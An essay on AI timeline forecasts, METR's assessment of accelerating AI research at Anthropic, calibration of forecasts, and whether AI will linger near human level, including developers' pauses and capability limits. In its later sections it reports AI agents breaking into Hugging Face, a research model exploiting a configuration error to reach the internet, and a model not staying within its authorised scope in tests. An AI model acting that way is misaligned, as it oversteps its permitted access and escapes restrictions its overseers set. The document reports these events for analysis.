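Anthropic attached no probability to "we expect", but Redwood Research assumed that it meant about 50%. Amodei's other remarks from the time vary in confidence. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord quotes him saying in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything was "most likely" to come in 2026 or 2027. A month later, Amodei said it would "possibly" come by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030.

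It also treated early 2027 as a deadline, so a critic has to argue about the speed of AI progress rather than raise the narrow-band objection. Even odds on the six months from October 2026 to March 2027 alone would have required Anthropic to know the date to within a few months, two years ahead. Even odds on "by March 2027" allow an earlier arrival, and Redwood Research supposed that a forecaster with that view would give more than 25% to dates before October 2026.

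Redwood Research did so and put the chance at about 6%. METR's trend implied that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed at half of 16-hour tasks and 80% of three-hour tasks, far short of running a research laboratory. To show how fast AI would have to improve instead, Redwood Research compressed the timetable of *AI 2027* to 60% of its length. It also suggested halving METR's time horizons to estimate how long a task AI could do inside an AI company, where the work is less tidy than in a test.

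The table compares that timetable with later evidence. The last two rows draw on METR's review of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026.

| Date | What AI would have to do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Most engineering tasks that take a day | Claude Mythos Preview's horizon of at least 16 hours, halved, is at least a working day |
| June 2026 | Most tasks that take two weeks (80 hours) | GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon, halved, is 6, 36 or over 135 hours, depending on how METR treats cheating |
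| September 2026 | Most tasks that take many months, with engineers working five times as fast | Anthropic's staff reported speed-ups of up to 12 times in October, which METR considered very weak evidence |
| December 2026 | Virtually all research engineering | Staff told METR that AI mainly assisted researchers |

AI was roughly on schedule in the spring, but perhaps not by the summer. The trend Redwood Research relied on was too slow, since METR reported a 16-hour horizon about seven months early, though with a wide interval. But AI can improve faster than the trend and still miss the deadline. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a November statement by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. According to him, METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

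As of December 2026, nothing public shows that powerful AI exists, and Redwood Research's deadline is seven months away. If the forecast fails, that will be modest evidence against Anthropic's judgement. A 50% forecast implies a 50% chance of failure and a 6% forecast implies a 94% chance, so a failure would favour the 6% forecast by less than two to one. A success would favour Anthropic by about eight to one.

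### A scenario, a most likely year and a median

*AI 2027* has a year in its title, but it is a scenario, which describes one possible course of events in detail. Scenario writers have to choose dates for the events, just as they have to choose a leading company, and they may consider the whole sequence unlikely. The dates need not match the year they think most likely, or their median, the year by which they think the event has an even chance of having happened.

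The three differed for Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author. According to Ord, a few years earlier Kokotajlo's median for AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs had been 2027, which explains the title. By the time he and his colleagues were writing the scenario, his median had moved later, and 2027 illustrated an early arrival.

Ord also reproduces a forecast that Kokotajlo made after publication, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Since he gave at least 10% to dates before 2028, he gave 2028 itself at most about 18%. He gave 28% to the current US presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to everything later.

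That spread shows that Kokotajlo wasn't sure of 2027, but it doesn't resolve Ord's complaint about how people hear a date. Ord says academics may mean a median when they name a year, but most people take it as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. Almost everyone would hear "four years" as three to five. Many news outlets reported *AI 2027* as a precise prediction, and Ord expects some people to dismiss its authors and others who worry about AI if 2027 passes uneventfully.

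A second criticism is that nobody can predict when a research breakthrough will come. Redwood Research thought powerful AI by early 2027 would probably need one, and estimated that breakthroughs large enough to break the trend come about once a decade. If they come at random at that rate, the chance of one in any given half-year is about 5%. The criticism is right about any forecast that depends on a single missing idea. It has less force against a forecast based on a trend made up of many small improvements, just as a shopkeeper who can't say when the next customer will come in may still predict the week's sales quite well. One of the main disagreements between the two sides is whether AI research is still missing such an idea.

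The best defence of the scenario is that other people can check it, which they can't yet do with a forecast of "some time this century". In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with what had happened by February 2026. Progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised the 65% to about 75%.

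Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own predictions, however, and the result depends on how they average. Grouping the predictions by category gave 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace, while treating them individually gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In the scenario, AI takes over programming and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. They calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, this stage would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. More importantly, a correct prediction about programming tools in 2025 is little evidence that the stage will happen at all.

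### How the dates moved in 2026

The group has kept publishing forecasts for several milestones that are easy to confuse. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can take over AI research, so that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

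| Forecast made | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Median of late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Median of mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | SAR | 50% before 2029 |
| Before November 2026 | Lifland | SAR | Median of about 2030 |
| November 2026 | All the authors | SAR | Likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | All the authors | TED-AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 |

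*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives reasons for the first shift. METR had revised its measurements, and new models had kept to the faster trend. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, and he lowered that to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That last change was a judgement about what the milestone requires, not a measurement, and at a steady four months per doubling it alone brings the date forward by about six months.

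In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates were only slightly earlier and that they felt somewhat more confident. It was still unclear which time horizon an Automated Coder would need, so they now preferred to estimate how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers, subtract 1 so that no help counts as zero, and extrapolate the growth of the result.

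Less than three months later, all of them expected SAR in 2027. If SAR were equally likely to arrive in every month, Kokotajlo's August forecast would mean a monthly chance of about 2.4%, while better-than-even odds by the end of 2027 would mean at least 5%.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The main cause of that change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. Mowshowitz quotes their conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). The researchers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and would not have been surprised if the true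 figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The most precise public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the reason. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed that this share was very uncertain.

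With only a year of data, it is hard to tell a lasting rise in speed from a single jump. If a company normally gained 15 points a year, a gain of 28 in one year could mean that it now gains 28 every year, or that it gained its usual 15 and one unusually good model added 13. The first reading predicts another 28 points next year, and the second predicts 15. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could support the second reading, with the jump at Claude Mythos Preview, but thinks the unreleased models rule it out. Including the unreleased models also raised the estimate from the 1.7 times that Anthropic had published earlier.

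Infobae reports that METR gave reasons why its figure might be too high. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. Outsiders can't settle the matter without the evidence that Anthropic removed. McCandlish accepted that the removals made the work harder to check, but said that revealing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster.

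Inside access has not settled whether Anthropic has already crossed one of its own thresholds. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the removed evidence, thinks it already has. Twice the old rate is the middle of METR's range, so the published estimate doesn't show which of them is right. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed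 an early-warning threshold.

### From a faster pace to a date

Cotra's argument connects a doubling in the pace of AI progress to the more dramatic-sounding forecast of superhuman researchers within a year or so. AI improves because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If each contributes one unit of progress a year, doubling the pace means going from two units to four. If computing still contributes one, better methods must contribute three, so researchers have to find them three times as fast. If methods had contributed twice as much as computing to begin with, researchers would have to find them 2.5 times as fast.

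Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiments matter equally, and progress in methods rises with the square root of labour. To find methods two to three times as fast, researchers would therefore need four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to about ten times because they have already used up the easy ideas, compared with the 12 times that Anthropic's staff had reported.

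The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because METR gave the staff's answers little weight and the square root is an assumption. If labour counted for 70% and experiments for 30%, the same step would give a multiple of roughly three to five instead of four to nine. Cotra calls her figure very uncertain, and she describes her conclusion that compounding progress would lead to superintelligence within a year as a "naive extrapolation".

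In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's estimate to mean that AI's help alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. They tried several other methods and also filtered the model's simulated futures to keep only those that matched METR's figure.

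| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Filtered model | Median of February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth of AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's usefulness to researchers per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |

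The five results lie within about a year and a half of each other, but they are not independent. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, and an error in METR's estimate or the staff's reports would affect several rows.

The earliest date deserves the least trust. Keeping only the simulations that match an outcome the model rated very unlikely leaves the most extreme ones, in which AI usually already had unusually good research judgement. If the outcome was rated unlikely because the model was built wrongly, the remaining simulations may be wrong too. When the forecasters also required simulations to show a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the dates moved later. They looked for the model's mistake but reached no strong conclusion.

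METR's lower figure would be much less surprising. If Anthropic is progressing 1.3 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI's help has made progress about 1.24 times as fast. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of between 1.15 and 1.3 times for the year. METR's range therefore runs from a speedup Greenblatt had expected to one the AI Futures Project thought almost impossible.

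The new forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, so the overall chance that SAR will arrive in 2027 is lower. If the chance were 60% without such a slowdown, and there were a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent SAR from arriving that year, the overall chance would be 48%, and "likely in 2027" would no longer be true.

### Lower odds and later dates

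Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but not with its size. In a later post, he puts SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. If nobody slowed AI down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to SAR at the end of 2028. His forecast and the AI Futures Project's fall on opposite sides of 50%, but if he means 45% and they mean 55%, they should make almost the same plans. Nothing that happens in 2027 will show which of those two forecasts was better.

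Other forecasts give later dates. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even among people who fear a catastrophe from AI, most think the extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months. Naam thinks his figures from inside OpenAI and Google are also evidence against the AI Futures Project's recent forecasts. He uses little or no data from Anthropic because the company has not released comparable figures. METR measured how quickly one company's models improve on well-specified tasks, while Naam looks at how long a task AI can manage in ordinary work elsewhere, so they could both be right. SAR would also need to be able to manage long tasks in ordinary work.

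The Forecasting Research Institute's dates are decades later. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert puts AGI at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047. AGI here means AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. The experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40% (half of 80%), and their date for even odds is later than 2050.

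Most of the gap between this and the AI Futures Project's dates is probably real disagreement about whether AI will speed up its own development and how far success on tests carries over to other work. Timing may explain some of it, since the institute surveyed its panel in April and May, before METR's assessment. The definitions don't explain the gap. TED-AI has to surpass the top experts rather than the best tenth of professionals, so if anything it should arrive later. "Every occupation" is stricter than "virtually all tasks", but that would hardly add twenty years.

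### What a change of forecast shows

Good forecasters change their minds, so a changed date is not necessarily a fault. It suggests a fault if someone could have predicted the change. Forecasters are calibrated if their stated probabilities match frequencies, so that events they give 70% happen about 70% of the time. Someone who gives an event 30% today, and expects to give it 40% next month, already has reason to say 40%. If news will either raise the 30% to 60% or lower it to 10%, the rise must have a 40% chance and the fall 60%, so that the average is still 30%. A calibrated forecaster's probability for a fixed event can therefore change a lot, but the forecaster can't expect it to rise or fall on average.

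This also limits how often large swings should happen. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 15% chance, about fifteen will happen. If the forecaster later raised forty of them to 50%, about twenty would have to happen, which is too many. At most thirty can ever reach 50%. A single jump from 15% to 50% can be reasonable, but a forecaster who makes such jumps most of the time is doing something wrong.

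Median dates are hard to test because they drift even when the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. If AGI has the same chance of arriving every year and the median is eight years away, then after a year without AGI the median is still eight years away. The date has moved a year later, as anyone could have predicted for a year without AGI. This may explain part of why Kokotajlo's dates moved later after he first settled on 2027, but the passing of time alone can't explain a move to an earlier date.

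On Metaculus, the forecast for the first general AI moved from 2049 to 2033 between 2021 and 2023. If the question stayed the same, the date then moved by only about another year in the three years to July 2026. The early drift looks like bias, since halfway through it a forecaster could have guessed which way the date would move next, but anyone who had extended it past 2023 would have been badly wrong. The forecasters may also have been reacting to one large surprise, the success of language models. That news reached all of them at the same time, so even a thousand revised forecasts would be closer to one observation than to a thousand independent ones.

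The AI Futures Project's dates first moved later, then moved earlier three times in 2026. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would go the same way one time in four, so this is weak evidence of bias. Mowshowitz nevertheless makes the complaint in its strongest form. He argues that the companies had been saying for months that their research was speeding up, and that people who needed METR to tell them so should have changed their forecasts sooner.

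The size of the last revision is more informative than its direction. The group became somewhat more confident in August, and by November it believed that an event had occurred to which its most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance. People who publish many forecasts should expect this now and then, but it is still a reason to think that the August distribution was too narrow. The November distribution may be too narrow as well, in which case SAR could come well after 2027.

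### Planning for a range of dates

Ord advises holding broad timelines instead of choosing between short and long ones. Informed people disagree by decades, and anyone with a narrow forecast has to assume that nearly everyone who disagrees sees things less clearly. Most of the forecasters have wide distributions themselves. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI who expected much later dates, each forecast when AI could do 99% of remote jobs. Their medians were far apart but their distributions overlapped a good deal, and Ord thinks averaging the three would be reasonable.

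A broad forecast changes what is worth doing. If transformative AI comes in 2028, it will probably arrive under the same US president and from the same leading companies as today. If it comes in 2035, different companies may lead, the balance of power between the United States and China may have changed, and the public may be angry about unemployment. Plans that depend on today's circumstances would then be useless, but slow projects, such as training researchers or founding a new field, would have had time to produce results. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, and he gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving sooner than that. He used to think there was no time to write another book, but now thinks that argument is weaker than it seemed.

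Those who expect AI soon can reply that priorities should depend on how much good preparation would do, as well as on probability. Society is least prepared for an early arrival and would have to do the work before it happens, whereas there will be time later to prepare for a late one. If powerful AI has a 20% chance of coming within five years, but a pound spent on that case does four times as much good as a pound spent on later ones, the early and later cases deserve equal attention. Lifland and colleagues go further and call for the whole industry to pause, because they think companies are not on course to make a SAR safe by 2027.

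Ord accepts the principle and recommends that governments, universities and charities give early dates more weight than their probability alone would justify. He doubts that specialists in AI risk should shift any further toward early dates, since many of them already work as if AI were certain to come soon, and the first person to prepare for a case usually does more good than the hundredth. Mowshowitz starts from much earlier dates and reaches a similar rule. He writes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback in case the crucial events come later.

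The extra weight belongs in the plan, not the forecast. A minister can spend half the budget on a case with a 20% chance and still tell the public that the chance is 20%. If she says "2027" to get people to act, they may no longer listen to her in 2028, when most of the risk would still be ahead by Ord's figures.

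## Whether AI will stay near human level

A correct forecast of when AI will be able to do most office work can still leave open what happens afterwards. Some people picture AI staying at about that level for decades, as capable as a good colleague but never far beyond the best humans. Critics often argue that the range of human ability is tiny, so AI will pass through it almost as soon as it gets there.

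### The short distance from ordinary to brilliant

In a 2017 Slate Star Codex post, *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Scott Alexander set out Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of the argument. A mouse and a chimpanzee are very far apart in their neurons, brain structure and the evolutionary work that separates them, while an average person and Einstein are almost the same, though people tend to imagine all four as roughly equally spaced on a scale of intelligence. Someone who expects AI to match a mouse in 2020, a chimpanzee in 2030 and an average person in 2040 therefore shouldn't assume that it will take until 2050 to match Einstein, because for all we know it could do so the day after it matches the average person.

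Katja Grace of AI Impacts had already answered this reasoning in 2015. She imagined a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, although some can do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. The slowest has a broken fuel tank, which someone could mend in an afternoon. A person whose homemade car matches the slowest one would be wrong to expect it to match the fastest soon, because engineers needed about two centuries to get from the first cars to rocket cars. People may likewise share one design that works better in some of them than in others.

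Her second point is that new harmful mutations appear in every generation even as natural selection removes earlier ones, so some people's brains will always work less well than the design allows. That would be true whether the design was easy or hard to improve, so we can't infer much from the spread of human ability about how long engineers will need to cross it.

Grace's reply removes a reason to expect a fast crossing without showing that the crossing would be slow. A reader offered her a different argument for speed. Evolution had produced humans from other mammals in about 100 million years without much pressure towards intelligence, so the reader inferred that the human brain probably works much like theirs and that AI that saw as well as a mammal would be most of the way to superhuman. Grace answered that a single insight rarely produces sharp progress. She knew of only about five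 cases in which a technology had suddenly advanced by at least 15 years' worth of ordinary progress.

### Chess, Go and cars

Past contests between people and machines are better evidence than brains, because they show how long engineers took to get machines from the bottom of the human range to the top. Alexander found Yudkowsky's argument convincing until he saw the data Grace had collected. Chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best.

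The board game Go can be used to argue that AI crosses the human range slowly or that it crosses quickly. In 1997 the best program beat an eleven-year-old who had given it a large head start. As of September 2015 no program had ever beaten a professional without a head start, and in March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one. Progress from the child's level to the champion's took about twenty years, but the part above the weakest professionals took about six months. The crossing time therefore depends on where the crossing starts. The range from ordinary office workers to the best experts is only the upper part of the human range, so the fifty years for chess is too long an estimate for crossing it.

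On Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander considers several reasons why the crossings took so long. Human brains may be badly suited to chess, just as a powerful computer would calculate slowly if it had to use a calculator that a child had built from blocks in *Minecraft*. But brains are well suited to driving, and in 2017 self-driving cars also seemed stuck between the worst human drivers and the best. Another possible reason is that machines are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others. Self-driving cars had faster reflexes than any human driver but coped badly with ice and with animals on the road. Alexander still found it surprising that the average so often fell within the human range.

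He also considered that the human range may really be wide. In one sample of 46 men, brain volume ran from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a spread nearly as large as the gap between the smallest of those brains and a chimpanzee's. He called brain size a very weak measure of intelligence and did not put much trust in this explanation. If the range is wide, steady progress would take a long time to cross it. Evolution would also have scaled intelligence up quickly once it had a design that worked, and engineers might be able to do the same.

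A commenter on the post pointed out a bias in the evidence. People stage contests between humans and machines only where both have a chance of winning, so nobody races a computer at adding up a spreadsheet. The record therefore omits tasks where machines passed through the range of human ability almost instantly, which makes the average time to cross that range look longer than it was.

### Fast and slow crossings since 2025

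Language models have produced examples of both. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved math problems for over a year. After the company upgraded the underlying model in 2026, it began to get answers to long-standing questions one after another. This is OpenAI's own account, but it resembles the end of the climb in Go.

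AI also advanced quickly in computer security. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity ability. The company first treated a new model as High in February 2026, as a precaution, and rated GPT-6 Astra Critical on 1 September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the Critical rating means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's models therefore went from High to Critical in about seven months, or less if the first rating was premature.

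Other abilities have barely improved. GPT-5 was no better than GPT-4 at storing long-term memories, and METR's staff found no use for the tests that AI models designed.

AI may pass through human level quickly even if one of its abilities improves slowly. Suppose poor memory is all that prevents AI from doing most office jobs, and that its other abilities keep improving. When someone fixes the memory, AI might pass the ordinary worker and the best expert at almost the same time. Alexander lends this some support in Astral Codex Ten. He thinks AI is in a sense already intelligent enough for most knowledge work, but that confusion, invented facts and a poor grasp of its situation hold it back. But a weakness that matters only for work of genius will keep AI near human level for longer. Alexander gives the example of an AI that beats experts in a contest and then completely loses track of the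 problem.

### What Alexander's odds imply

Alexander gave a 25% chance that AI would stay in the office-work band for less than a year, 50% for less than four years and 75% for less than ten. He argues mainly that in many fields AI has gone from worse than a child to expert level within a few years, and that the remaining distance is smaller. He also notes that chess and Go programs took only a few years to go from beating some professionals to beating everyone.

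Combined with his dates for AGI, these odds gave about a 21% chance that AI would be in the band in 2030 and a 23% chance in 2034. For 2040 the same method gives a range of 13% to 22%, because he does not say how much longer than ten years the slowest quarter of crossings would take.

The next table keeps his arrival dates and changes only the time AI spends in the band.

| Time in the band | Chance that AI is in it on a given date in 2034 |
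|---|---|
| One day | 0.01% |
| One year | 3.6% |
| Four years | 14% |
| Alexander's spread of durations | 23% |
| Fifty years | 50% |

If AI crossed the human range in a day, as in Yudkowsky's illustration, the chance of finding it in that range would be about one in 10,000. That is less likely than a nickel landing on its edge, so the comparison with a coin would be fair. If AI took as long to cross the whole range as chess programs did, it would still be there in 2034, no matter when it had entered by then. Choosing between these answers requires evidence about how fast AI will cross, and the similarity of human brains is weak evidence about that.

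The best AI in laboratories may also pass human level long before the AI used in ordinary offices does. Alexander's median estimate is that AI will take ten years to go from being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to actually doing half of them, but only four years to surpass the top geniuses. He therefore expects that superhuman AI will probably exist before human-level AI has finished spreading. An office worker in the 2030s could reasonably say that AI had been near human level for years, even though its developers had much stronger systems.

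### Why progress might slow near human level

Anyone who expects AI to stay near human level for long needs to identify a cause that would slow progress specifically around that level. Language models' dependence on human writing is one candidate, and Alexander agrees that it should make progress within the human range easier than progress beyond it. But a text can contain more than its writer could have worked out alone. A laboratory report includes a result that the researchers learned only by doing the experiment, so a model that could reliably predict such results would be better at predicting them than the researchers were. The mathematical results also suggest that human writing does not strictly limit what models can do where a computer or an expert can check the answer.

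The people who build AI are at human level themselves, and they may find it harder to improve a system they no longer understand. In an online discussion, one person imagined Martians whose AI research slowed as it approached Martian intelligence, a level with no significance for anyone else. This person gave less than a 20% chance that the best AI would stay roughly at human level for fifty years or more, but thought it was more likely to stay there that long than at any other level.

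Engineers have nevertheless built chess programs that beat every engineer, because the engineers only had to recognise which version won. AI could also take over some of the research. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI says AI has already had meaningful input into the design of its latest models, though the company attributes its rapid progress in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing. If AI became as good as human researchers, a company could run many copies of it, so the limit set by human researchers would loosen just as AI reached their level.

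Physical shortages are a poorer explanation, because they would have to come while AI was in the office-work band. Alexander expects a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028. By his dates, there is only about a 29% chance that AI will have reached the band by then, so the shortage is more likely to delay its arrival than to keep it there. AI that could do office jobs would also earn its developer money to buy more chips, which could help it move past the band.

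Safety measures also use computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. For a company whose computing power doubles every year, that amounts to a one-time delay of about three months, which would not keep AI at any particular level.

### Stopping on purpose

Developers can decide not to train or release a model, whereas nobody can steer a coin once it is in the air. Dario Amodei (2026) makes a similar point about risk in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the choices of developers and governments change the odds of disaster, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. If developers wanted AI to remain at some level, they might make an otherwise unlikely outcome likely, though the events of 2026 show how hard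 that is.

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Such a pledge is weakest when several companies are close together, which is also when pausing would set a company back most.

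OpenAI's Critical threshold looked more like a fixed line. On 7 August the company said it "cannot rule out" that Astra would reach it. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold. OpenAI said it paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began giving selected customers access two days later. OpenAI thus needed 25 days to decide whether a finished model had reached the threshold, and the rating then led to stronger safeguards rather than a halt.

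OpenAI was also rewriting the framework during those weeks, after its own agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. It may have had good reasons to change the rules, but a company that sets its own limits can also move them when it gets close to them.

In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company paused training of its most capable models. It resumed training after 11 days, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and repaired the flaws they found. The work had value for security, but 11 days is little time on the scale of AI progress. If time horizons double every four months, an 11-day delay makes them about 6% shorter than they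 would have been. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in an earlier review, and had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

Restricting access can keep the AI that most people use within a band of capability for a while, but the best AI can still improve. Reuters reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. But the training results OpenAI published in November already included a GPT-6.2 and a stronger internal model. The same month, it released a second model with a Critical rating. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that only a small group of vetted customers got access at first, and that OpenAI planned to widen it within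 weeks.

Anthropic came closer to delaying progress itself. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's 30 November announcement that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that its main purpose was to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend.

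*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post in the newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that outsiders never saw the original start date and cannot check the new one, and notes that Anthropic released two models on 9 November. It concedes that the delay is probably real, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new leading model for research that would make later models more capable, and it wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. These waits would slow AI's help with its own development. Amodei still considers a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable.

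### Knowing where to stop

To stop AI inside a band, a developer has to know that the AI has crossed the lower threshold but not the upper one, which requires a measurement error smaller than the band. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 equalled about 15 months of progress. With an error that large, a developer could not be sure that a model was inside a band as narrow as the seven months between OpenAI's two security ratings. The developer also has to improve its models in steps small enough not to skip the band.

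In November OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a finer measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare how well their models predict text after pretraining. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next in a text of N tokens, then

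log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Lower values mean better predictions. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would score 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

The Free Press Journal lists the abilities that OpenAI saw at different scores on its own test data.

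| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 could usefully reason in steps |
| Below 0.8 | Transformative abilities in computer security and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | Expected next, abilities unknown |

Pachocki wants developers to commit to limits based on this score and other measurements, and to stay within them until they can monitor AI well enough. The score can measure small improvements, but nobody knows which abilities will come with them. Pachocki says it was not obvious in advance that the earlier abilities would appear where they did, and that OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that no one on Earth had predicted the earlier abilities.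 A developer could therefore stop at exactly 0.70 and find the model already past the threshold that mattered.

A model can also become much more capable while its perplexity hardly changes. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although they were released almost three years apart. OpenAI made most of its progress between them through later stages of training and through models that reason before they answer. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stay at GPT-4's perplexity, they could still have built GPT-5.2 without breaking the agreement. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, sensibly recommends using perplexity alongside other evaluations, but those evaluations have the errors that made a finer measure attractive.

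The scores are also hard to compare between companies. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki accepts that developers train and test on different data, and hopes they can find a way to convert between their scores. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's head of AI thinks the scores can't be compared directly. Pachocki has not proposed a first limit or a date for one.

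### Getting others to stop

If only the leading company stops, the best AI stays in the band until a competitor passes the upper threshold. Amodei writes that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Unless rivals slowed down too, the best AI would stay in the band a few months longer if the leader stopped for good, and at most a year longer if all the US companies did. With Alexander's arrival dates, three more months would raise the chance that the best AI is in the band on a given date around 2030 by about one percentage point, and a year would raise it by less than four.

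Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China, so it probably requires an international agreement. He would pause research as soon as possible to buy time and show China that the United States was serious. Amodei fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Both accept that rivals limit how long one country can wait, but Lifland thinks a deal might remove that limit.

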